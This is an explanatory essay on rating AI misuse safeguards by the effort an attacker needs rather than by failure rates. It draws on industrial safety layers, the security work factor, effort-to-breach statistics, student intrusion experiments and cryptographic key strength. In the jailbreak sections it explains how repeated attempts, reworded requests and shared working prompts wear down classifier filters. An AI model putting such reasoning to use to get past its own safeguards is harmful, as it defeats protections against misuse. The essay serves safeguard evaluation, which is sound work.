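# Measuring AI safeguard strength by attacker effort rather than failure probability

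## Failure rates and attacker effort as two measures of protection

Engineers rate protective measures in two main ways. Safety engineers, who deal with accidents, use failure rates, such as the share of occasions on which a chemical plant's relief valve stays shut when it needs to open. Security engineers, who deal with people trying to get past the protection, mostly rate it by attacker effort, meaning the time, money, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs to defeat it. Both approaches are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where developers and governments need to know how strong a model's defences against misuse are.

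A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people getting harmful help from an AI model, such as help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The definition in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests leading models, covers only technical measures. Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate programs that read each prompt and each answer and block those that look dangerous. After release they watch for suspicious use, and they can ban accounts or ask for proof of identity. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this combination defence-in-depth, and it is meant to limit the harm when a single safeguard fails. Help Net Security's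 *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual image for it, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which one slice covers the holes in the next.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its misuse safeguards. Developers pay or invite groups of people, called red teams, to find jailbreaks before real attackers use them. The most common score from this testing is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack works. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Asking whether a system can be broken therefore doesn't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. Comparing them requires a measure of degree, such as the attack success rate,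 which is similar to the measure that safety engineers already use.

### Failure on demand and the arithmetic of layers

That measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a plant's protective layer fails when it is needed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides these probabilities into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training guide from an industry group, lists them as follows.

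| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The numbers come largely from records of wear. One valve assembly in the guide develops about 2.1 dangerous hidden faults per million hours. If the plant tests it once a year, a hidden fault goes undetected for an average of half a year, or 4,380 hours. Multiplying the fault rate by that time gives a probability of about 0.009 that the valve is already broken when the plant needs it.

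Few plants rely on one layer of protection. Engineers assess several layers together using layers-of-protection analysis, which chemical companies developed in the 1990s and which spread after a textbook appeared in 2001. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong in a year, multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure, and compares the result with a target.

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through a case modelled on the Buncefield explosion of 2005, when a petrol tank at a British fuel depot overflowed and the vapour ignited. Operators fill the tank 50 times a year and connect the wrong tank about once in 200 fillings, or once every four years. Three layers of protection can then prevent an overflow: a high-level alarm, a cross-check by a second operator, and an automatic trip.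 Each fails one time in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in 1,000 chance that all three fail, so the mistake causes an overflow once in 4,000 years. An explosion also requires calm weather (a probability of 0.03) and ignition (0.8), which reduces the rate to 6 explosions per million years. Chambers then adds four other ways for the accident to start and gets a total of about 22 per million years against a target of 0.1, so the site needs a further SIL 2 system.

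Failure rates are an appealing measure because three mediocre layers combine into one good one, and an engineer can work out with a short calculation how much more protection is needed.

### What the multiplication assumes

One assumption is that the layers fail independently. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped create LOPA, write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that the method cannot be used at all on layers that are not independent. In Chambers's example, the alarm takes its reading from the tank's level gauge, so it is useless when the accident begins with a stuck gauge. Chambers gives it a failure probability of 1 instead of 0.1 in that case.

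Even modest dependence removes most of the benefit of a second layer. The 61508 Association's guide pairs two of the valve assemblies described above, either of which can stop the flow. If they failed independently, both would fail about once in 10,000 demands. The guide assumes that 10% of faults affect both assemblies together, which raises the rate to about once in 950 demands, with nearly all of that risk coming from the shared faults.

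Plants can measure how often their safeguards fail. Bridges and colleagues cite company studies in which relief valves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. Workers had also left a neighbouring block valve shut 1% to 4% of the time, which made the relief valve useless. In response, the committee that wrote the industry's guidelines set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site could prove a lower figure. Workers forget to reopen the valve at roughly the same rate from one year to the next.

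The other assumption is that demands arrive without regard to where the protection is weak. A pump is no more likely to overfill a tank when the alarm is broken. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that conventional risk assessment suits earthquakes and tornadoes for this reason, and fails for attackers who do research before they choose. They imagine an attacker with two plans, one with a 60% chance of working and the other with 30%. A defender who relies on those odds expects the attacker to try the first plan and fail 40% of the time. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether each plan will work. There is a 72% chance that at least one will, and the attacker acts only in that case, so every attack the defender sees succeeds. An attacker can get some of the same advantage by waiting for a day when the odds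 are good.

Attackers can also cause failures that would otherwise be independent to happen together. Plants keep the system that runs the process physically separate from the system that shuts it down in an emergency, so that one broken part cannot disable both. But Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) point out in *Cyber LOPA* that a data link often connects the two. An intruder who takes over the first system can use the link to reach the second, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities no longer gives the probability that both fail.

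Something similar happened in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), attackers from a Russian state research institute moved through the plant's office and control networks to the emergency shutdown controllers and installed software that gave them complete remote control. Bugs in that software triggered a safe shutdown, which led investigators to it. Records of worn parts could not have predicted the attack, because the attackers targeted the controllers for their protective role.

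### Many attempts at one filter

The same problem arises with an AI filter. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get a particular harmful answer, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% for 69 attempts, 63% for 100, and over 99% for 500.

In a plant that needs its relief valve once in ten years, a failure probability of 0.01 means one failure in a thousand years on average. Someone typing prompts can test an AI safeguard 500 times in a day. Layers do help. If three independent filters each miss one attempt in ten, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for a 63% chance of getting past all three. But the attacker chooses how many attempts to make, so a failure rate means little without an estimate of the effort each attempt takes. If a filter has a failure probability of 0.01 and the developer bans an account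 after ten blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker a little under a 10% chance of success, and the filter's strength then depends partly on how hard it is to open new accounts.

Real attempts are not independent, and a 1% attack success rate can describe two very different filters. If a test sends many different harmful requests once each and 1% get through, the filter might have a 1% chance of missing any request on each try. An attacker who keeps resending a request would then eventually get it through. Or the filter might always miss the same 1% of requests and always catch the rest, in which case resending a blocked request would never work. An attacker who rewords the request and learns from each refusal may do better than either case suggests.

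Attackers can also reuse a successful attack. Someone who finds a prompt that works can send it again or give it to others. For anyone who has the prompt, the filter's failure probability is now close to 1, even if the filter still blocks 99% of everyone else's attempts. Mechanical failures are harder to reuse, since a saboteur learns little from one stuck relief valve about how to make the next one stick, and the plant repairs the valve. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) makes the general point that once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the intrusions that follow the first have to be counted separately.

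Littlewood and Strigini also show what happens to the multiplication when two layers share weak spots. Let *Q*_A and *Q*_B be the average probabilities that detectors A and B miss an attack, and let θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*) be the probabilities that they miss one specific attack *x*. If the two detectors behave independently on any given attack, then

P(both miss) = *Q*_A × *Q*_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B. In some experiments with duplicate software, it was much larger than the product before it.

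For example, suppose that nine in ten attacks are ordinary and each detector misses 5% of them, while the rest are awkward and each detector misses 55% of them. Each detector then misses 10% of attacks on average, so simple multiplication predicts that 1% will pass both. The formula, which accounts for the two kinds of attack, gives 3.25%. Both figures assume a fixed mix of attacks, but the attacker chooses the mix. Someone who sends only awkward attacks gets past the same two detectors 30% of the time.

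Careful design can make the covariance negative, with each layer strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing detectors on that basis, even over a pair with better individual scores. They also want test results broken down by type of attack, since an average hides the weaknesses an attacker will look for. Failure rates remain useful for users who don't try to get around a filter, but for those who do, the natural measure is how much effort it takes.

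### The work factor

Security engineers have called that cost the "work factor" since at least the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) took the term from physical security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on design principles for secure computers. The work factor is the cost of getting around a protection, and designers should compare it with the resources of a likely attacker.

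Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, would need 53 days of nonstop typing to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought one might consider such a password adequate. A large computer that tries a million passwords a second would finish in under half a second. The password and the chance that a single random guess is right are the same in both cases, but the attacker's equipment differs, so a work factor means little without a description of the attacker.

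Industrial standards now contain both kinds of scale. The IEC, which publishes IEC 61508 with its failure bands, also helps to develop IEC 62443, a cybersecurity series for the same sort of plant. IEC 62443 also has four levels, but these match the required defences to the strength of the adversary. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes the first three without using probabilities. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 2 against deliberate ones by people with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control systems.

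Saltzer and Schroeder had reservations about the work factor, despite their password example, and listed it among the principles that apply "only imperfectly to computer systems". One can count possible passwords, but there are many other protections that no systematic search can defeat, even in principle. To get past those, an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in how the system was built, and Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long this takes. The difficulty stems from the general goal of security, which is to prevent all unauthorised use. To prove success, a designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

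Refusal training and classifiers are among the hard cases. There is no equivalent of 26⁴ for prompts, and nobody can tell from a classifier's design how many hours a skilled person will need to find a jailbreak. The estimate has to come from watching people try, and it will be uncertain.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies when an attacker acts deliberately, because the system's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, so to the owner it is a random event. They concede that the estimates will depend heavily on expert judgement, and that past statistics are almost no help in predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. They propose measuring the time to the first successful intrusion. Replacing time with effort gives an effort-to-breach distribution, the probability that a system has been breached after a given amount of attacker effort.

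## Effort in the place of time

The effort-to-breach distribution adapts an idea from reliability engineering, which usually describes a device or program by the probability that it runs without failure for a given length of time. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted a similar description for security. Ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US Department of Defense's Orange Book, graded a computer system by its design and development process. A system with a higher grade might well be harder to break into, but the grade did not show how much harder, or guarantee that it was harder at all.

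Time is a less suitable measure for security than for reliability. A computer system with many vulnerabilities can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Attackers may also do most of their work on a different system of the same kind. Some attacks, such as bribery, take almost no time, and a bribe's chance of success depends on its size. A programmer who hides a malicious feature in a system does nearly all the work before the system goes into use. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with effort, which they meant to cover money, hours, experience and ability.

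Reliability engineers already make similar substitutions because calendar time is a poor guide to how much stress a system has been under. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, they count the demands on it, and for software they often measure running time.

### The distribution and its hazard rate

Let *E* be the effort spent up to the next breach. Nobody knows *E* in advance, so Littlewood and colleagues treat it as a random variable. The probability that the system survives an amount of effort *e* is

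R(e) = P(E > e).

The probability that a breach has happened by then is F(e) = 1 − R(e), and the probability density f(e) is the slope of F(e). Dividing the density by the probability of survival gives the hazard rate:

h(e) = f(e) / R(e).

The hazard rate is the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort, given that all effort so far has failed. If an attacker has worked for 40 hours without success and the hazard rate is then 0.01 per hour, the next hour has about a 1% chance of producing a breach.

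The simplest case is a constant hazard rate, λ. An attacker who has failed for 40 hours is then no closer to success than one who has just started. The probability that the safeguard survives effort e is R(e) = exp(−λe), so the effort to breach follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. If the mean is 100 hours, an attacker who spends 10 hours succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−10/100), or about 9.5%.

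Now suppose that half of all attackers need 10 hours on average and the other half need 190, with a constant hazard for each person. The population mean is still 100 hours, but a randomly chosen attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding within 10 hours, because the chance is 63% for the fast half and 5% for the slow half.

| Hours spent by one attacker | Chance of a breach, everyone has a mean of 100 hours | Chance of a breach, half have a mean of 10 hours and half 190 |
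|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 34% |
| 50 | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 63% | 70% |
| 200 | 86% | 83% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

A developer who knew only the mean would badly underestimate the risk from casual attackers and slightly overestimate the risk from very persistent ones. The median is more informative. Half of all attackers succeed within 69 hours in the uniform population, and within only 22 hours in the mixed one.

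The mixed population's hazard rate also falls over time, even though no individual's does. It drops from about 5% per hour at the start to about 0.6% after 50 hours, because nearly all the fast attackers have succeeded and the people still trying are mostly slow. Someone looking at the combined results might mistake this change in the mix of attackers for the system getting harder to break as people work on it.

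The reason for the spread also matters, because adding testers helps much more when attackers differ than when the uncertainty is about the system. If everyone has the same constant hazard and works independently, one tester who spends 100 hours has the same 63% chance of finding a breach as ten testers who spend 10 hours each. Littlewood and colleagues derived this equivalence from what they called a very naive approach, and they asked whether it was reasonable. It fails in the mixed population, where the single tester has a 70% chance and the group has a 98% chance, since a random group of ten almost certainly includes someone fast. The spread could instead come from the system, with an even chance of a flaw that anyone would find in 10 hours on average, and everyone needing an average of 190 hours otherwise. In that case, the group and the single tester both have a 70% chance, because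 all ten testers face the same system.

### From effort to a yearly risk

System owners usually want to know the chance of a breach over a year or over the life of a system. Calculating it requires both the effort-to-breach distribution and the amount of effort attackers will spend over that period, which Littlewood and colleagues treat as a second random process. With a constant hazard and a mean of 100 hours to breach, the yearly chance of a breach is 9.5% if attackers spend 10 hours in total, and 99% if they spend 500. Any yearly estimate for AI misuse also needs both the distribution and an estimate of attacker effort.

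Littlewood and colleagues left the second process out of their theory, partly because data on it are hard to get and depend heavily on the setting. They also thought it more natural to treat security as a system's ability to resist a stated amount of effort. On that view, a system doesn't become more secure when attackers lose interest in it, although its owner is safer.

### How attackers depart from the model

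The hazard is constant only if each new attempt has roughly the same chance of success as the one before. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt this when attackers choose what to try. An attacker will probably start with her most promising ideas, so the hazard should fall as she works down her list. But she also learns from her failures, and perhaps from other people's, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel, making the exponential distribution a fair approximation. An owner who faces a long series of attackers, most of whom make a small effort and leave, might also see a nearly constant hazard. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data to settle the matter.

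Attackers also invent new methods. A reliability engineer can in principle list every input a program might receive, though the list may be too long to write in practice. Littlewood and colleagues were not sure that anyone could list every attack, since attackers try to think of ones that nobody has thought of before. A method that was unimaginable on the first day may become likely by the tenth, and attackers drop methods that have failed. Littlewood and colleagues did not think this ruled out using probability, since an unforeseen attack looks much the same to a system's owner as an unforeseen fault.

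Some attackers might never succeed, however long they tried. R(e) would then level off above zero. If there is a 20% chance that a system has no hole an attacker could ever find, R(e) never drops below 0.2, and the mean effort to breach is infinite, even though the chance of a breach within 10 hours could be high.

Failed attempts can be valuable to an attacker. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who guesses passwords at random from a list of *n* without repeating any. After *m* failures, the chance that the next guess works is 1/(*n* − *m*). For a four-letter password, that chance starts at 1 in 456,976 and reaches 1 in 1,000 once only 1,000 candidates remain. Even before a breach, the attacker could sell her list of failures to somebody who would then need far less effort to get in. An owner who counts only breaches would miss this progress. Littlewood and colleagues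 therefore suggest that a full theory should track the attacker's rewards as they build up, including what she learns, though they admit that rewards are much harder to measure than breaches.

The owner and the attacker also have different information, so they can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event. The owner may know the system well but not what attackers will try next, while the attacker knows what she will try but not whether it will work. The owner may also fail to notice some breaches and so overestimate the system's strength. Littlewood and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing the breaches the owner detected with those an all-seeing observer would have counted. If the owner was too optimistic during the test, the owner should assume the same about real use and correct for it.

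*E* refers only to the first breach through each vulnerability, because an unrepaired vulnerability can allow many more breaches with little extra effort. A mean of 100 hours to find a vulnerability doesn't indicate how much effort it takes to use it again.

### Student attackers at Chalmers

Littlewood and Brocklehurst joined researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg to find out whether anyone could collect the data that the theory needed. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment, which the researchers believed was the first of its kind. The target was a network of 22 Sun workstations and one file server that other people were using for their normal work. The researchers planted no vulnerabilities. The attackers were final-year master's students in computer engineering, chosen for their interest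 in computers. They had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server.

Twenty-two people came to the briefing in February 1993, and 13 of them later reported at least one attack or breach. The rules forbade them to work together. They had to fill in forms before, during and after each attack, reporting the hours they had spent and what they thought they had gained, and the system logged their commands. The researchers announced an end date only when activity had dwindled, because an earlier deadline would have changed how the students spent their effort.

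Over seven weeks the students submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students seem to have already known. Nine students tried to gain full control of a workstation by restarting it in a particular mode. All nine succeeded, and seven of them then used that control to take over the server. The system's administrator hardly noticed the experiment. He shut the system down a few times because of heavy loads, some of them caused by password-guessing programs, and he restored the main password after an attacker changed it.

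The experiment was much less successful at measuring effort. Some students reported the time they spent planning and others only the time they spent at the keyboard. Many filled in the forms late, or worked on several attacks at once and couldn't divide the hours between them. Even with perfect records, Olovsson and colleagues would have faced the harder problem of adding up different kinds of effort. One student might spend an hour setting up a free password-guessing program and then run it for a day on 22 machines. Another might spend several hours reading manuals to learn a trick that a classmate already knew. A third might set a trap and wait for another user to trigger it. The researchers had no way to convert these into a single number, even though they had chosen students with similar backgrounds to make the job easier.

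Motivation was another problem. Very few students tried other methods after one or two breaches, and many saw no point in continuing once they controlled the server. Olovsson and colleagues thought this was probably realistic for such attackers and such a system, but it left them with little information about the effort that harder attacks would need. They considered repairing each hole as a student found it, to make the student look for another, but concluded that this was probably impractical.

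More experiments followed, including one on a network of personal computers that Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) describe in *On the modelling of preventive security based on a PC network intrusion*. From data of this kind, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) proposed in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, the chance of success is small. *Security intrusion process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) adds that any breach at this stage is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, the attacker uses known methods, and the chance is considerably higher. In the innovative attack phase, the attacker has run out of known methods and has to invent new ones, and the chance falls again.

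During the standard attack phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional methods of reliability modelling might apply to security after all. This result is the best experimental support for a constant hazard, but it covers only the middle of three phases, and over all three the hazard rises and then falls. Times between breaches also differ from the effort needed for the first breach, since an attacker who has already broken in knows a good deal about the system.

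The middle phase matters most for a system that known methods can break. If a system already resists those methods, an attacker soon reaches the innovative phase. The pilot provided little evidence about that phase because the students generally didn't try anything they couldn't have imagined at the start. A developer whose system blocks all the known methods would therefore learn little from the exponential result about how long it would resist an inventive attacker.

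### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the exponential assumption on a far larger scale, using intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. If intrusions arrived at a constant rate, the times between them would follow an exponential distribution. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fitted those times significantly better. The time to a computer's first intrusion best fitted a long-tailed Pareto distribution, in which many computers suffer an intrusion early and some last far longer than an exponential distribution would predict. Later intrusions on the same computer also tended to come faster than earlier ones.

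Differences between computers could explain the Pareto result without any change in the hazard that each one faces. Suppose that each computer has its own constant hazard, λ, and that λ varies across the population according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with shape *a* and rate *b*. Averaging exp(−λt) over that distribution gives

R(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a),

which is a form of the Pareto distribution. It is the same effect as in the example with fast and slow attackers, but with a continuous range of hazards instead of two. So Holm's data don't rule out a constant hazard for one attacker using standard methods on one system. They do show that a single exponential curve, with one average rate, is a poor description of a large and varied population.

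Holm measured calendar time rather than effort. The time to a computer's first intrusion depends on both how well it resists attack and how often people attack it. A short time might mean that the computer has weak protection or that its user opens attachments carelessly. The data also cover only detected intrusions. The Chalmers experiments are closer to what Littlewood and colleagues had in mind, since the researchers could watch people work, but they studied small groups of students and had less data than Holm.

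### A weak hypothesis

Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008, classifying it by what researchers tried to measure, what they assumed and how they checked their results. Verendel found that the validity of most methods was still unclear, because researchers had rarely tested them against data from real systems. Many had also borrowed assumptions, such as the exponential distribution, from reliability theory and other fields without much evidence that they held for security.

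Verendel called it a weak hypothesis that numbers can correctly represent security. In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, the security writer Adam Shostack (2010) thought this hypothesis too broad to be worth testing. He compared it with the claim that numbers can correctly represent health, which few people would defend, although doctors measure many aspects of health and find the measurements useful. He also objected to the word "correctly", because a measurement can help people improve a system without being correct in any final sense. He suggested testing narrower hypotheses, such as whether quantification can make the confidentiality of information less bad.

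The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't answer Verendel's main complaint, the lack of testing. A commenter on Shostack's post predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion, unless researchers began to ask what experiment could prove them wrong. Another commenter had asked researchers why they worked as they did. Some said they had simplified their models to make the mathematics manageable, or that they left the empirical tests to others.

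Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a later review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple statistical relationships can produce spurious results. A bank that criminals attack every day may spend more on security than a small shop and still suffer more breaches, so a direct comparison would make the spending look harmful. To avoid this, a researcher has to account separately for the threat each organisation faces. Littlewood and colleagues drew a similar distinction between a system's resistance and the effort spent attacking it. The problem is far from solved for whole countries. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, policymakers still can't describe empirically how secure the digital world is.

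Claims about attacker effort can be quite specific. For example, a developer might state that at most 5% of professional testers with ordinary user access will get past a particular filter within 40 hours. If six out of 20 such testers succeeded in that time, the claim would be very hard to defend.

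## Cryptographic strength in bits and how it declines

Cryptographers have the most exact measure of attacker effort in use, and they can make a first estimate without recruiting testers. A cryptographic system has *n* bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2ⁿ operations. In the simplest case, an operation is one guess at a secret key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the work factor with a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities, or about 19 bits.

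Converting bits to time requires an assumption about the attacker's equipment. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the rate at which the largest supercomputers do simple arithmetic, 2⁸⁰ operations take two weeks and 2¹²⁸ take about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

Two systems with the same strength in bits can have different effort-to-breach distributions. Someone who guesses an *n*-bit key without repeating any guess has a chance of *m*/2ⁿ of finding it within *m* guesses, so an attacker who makes 2⁸⁰ guesses at a 128-bit key has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of success. By contrast, the best method for factoring a large number gathers a vast collection of partial results and combines them at the end, so an attacker who stops halfway has found no factors.

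### Key sizes and their equivalents

A key's length often exceeds its strength, because many systems allow attacks much faster than guessing. RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on a large number *N* that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the encryption. The general number field sieve, the best known method for ordinary computers, has a cost roughly proportional to

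exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, so RSA keys have to be long. Elliptic-curve keys can be shorter, with a length of about twice their strength in bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the following equivalents in its key-management guidance, SP 800-57. The last column is calculated at 10¹⁸ operations a second.

| Security level | Cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Time to break |
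|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits or less | Two-key triple DES | 1,024 bits | 160 to 223 bits | 2 weeks |
| 112 bits | Three-key triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224 to 255 bits | 165 million years |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256 to 383 bits | 10¹³ years |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384 to 511 bits | 2 × 10³² years |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

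The 2020 edition of SP 800-57 allows US agencies to protect new data at the 112-bit level only through 2030. A NIST transition plan drafted in 2024 is more lenient for RSA and elliptic curves. It deprecates 112-bit keys after 2030, meaning owners may still use them at their own risk, and disallows them after 2035. The monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed both dates in December 2026.

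The 2035 cut-off also applies to longer RSA and elliptic-curve keys, because a large quantum computer could break every key size in the table. The equivalents hold only against attackers with ordinary computers. An executive order has since moved the federal deadline for finishing the switch to quantum-resistant ("post-quantum") systems from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

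### Why the figure is not a proven minimum

A security level is based on the attacks people have found. Nobody has proved that breaking AES, the standard modern cipher, or factoring a 2,048-bit number requires a large amount of work. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the work a well-informed attacker has to do, and an attack that takes less work may exist.

Such a proof would be extremely hard to find. Anyone can quickly check a proposed factorisation, so proving that no efficient method can find one would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Rumours that AI models were close to an answer helped set off a week of public alarm about encryption, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending*.

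Cryptographers rely instead on conjectures about which problems are hard, which can turn out to be false. OpenAI recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that other researchers have already used the refutation in attacks on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several post-quantum systems.

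The estimated running time of the number field sieve rested on unproven assumptions until November 2026, when six AI-generated papers from Google Research proved it. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies those papers as a likely source of the rumours. The papers confirm the expected speed of a known attack but don't make it faster.

"Best known attack" also means the best publicly known attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, around 1990. Four years later, Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the company's cipher designers had known about the method since 1974 and had kept it secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA).

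### Faster hardware

The cipher those designers were working on became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 with 56-bit keys. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day by trying keys until one worked. In 1997 volunteers linked by the internet used the same method to find one in 96 days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, did it in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By 2006 German researchers had built a machine for about $10,000 that needed roughly a week to do the same.

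Designers can plan for this kind of decline. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, an attacker with a fixed budget gains two bits every three years, and a 128-bit key would take 108 years to become as cheap to search as a 56-bit key is now. Specialised machines are faster than general ones. Bitcoin miners reached a combined rate of about 10²¹ calculations a second in 2025. At that rate, 2⁸⁰ operations would take about 20 minutes, and 2¹¹² would take 165,000 years.

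### Better algorithms

SHA-1, a function that condenses any file into a 160-bit fingerprint, lost strength mainly because of better mathematical attacks. An attacker wants a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint. A plain search needs about 2⁸⁰ calculations rather than 2¹⁶⁰, because any two files in a growing collection might match. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed about 2⁶⁹. Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first actual collision in 2017 with about 2⁶³ calculations. They estimated that the heavier part of the work would cost $110,000 in the cheapest rented computing time. By 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin had reduced the cost of a collision to about $11,000.

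In 2012, the security writer Bruce Schneier published a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel, who expected a collision to cost $2.8 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. The real price fell somewhat faster, but the forecast still gave website owners and browser makers several years' notice.

Factoring records reflect both better algorithms and faster machines. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but a volunteer project factored one in 1994.

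| Number | Size | Factored | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 bits | April 1994 | About 1,600 machines over six months |
| RSA-155 | 512 bits | August 1999 | About 36 processor-years |
| RSA-768 | 768 bits | December 2009 | About 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | About 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years |

The units change because machines have changed, and a year of work on a modern graphics processor (GPU) equals many years on one processor core. Old targets also become trivial, such as RSA-100, a 100-digit number first factored in 1991. The program *cuda-mpqs* now factors it in 51 seconds on a single data-centre GPU.

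After 2020 the record stood for six years and then fell repeatedly within weeks. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of the 862-bit number RSA-260 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). His only early explanation was a joke about pencil and paper. Hall first reported in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had apparently not used AI, but a later account by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take about three times as much work as RSA-250, while the formula above gives a factor of 2.6.

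Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, finished factoring RSA-896, and he published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). He had used Claude, the company's AI, to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The run took ten days, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, 30 GPU-years would cost about $790,000.

These records came from better engineering of the same underlying method, so the formula for estimating the computation required still applies. By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much computation as breaking RSA-896. That is about 900 GPU-years, or eleven months on a thousand GPUs, which many companies could afford. A 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much computation as RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. These figures are rough because the formula omits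 some smaller terms and the memory an attacker needs, but even a thousandfold error wouldn't bring 2,048-bit keys within reach.

A new algorithm can also break a system outright. SIKE was a candidate in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards until 2022, when researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Earlier estimates of its strength had shown no sign of a gradual decline.

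### Flaws that bypass the calculation

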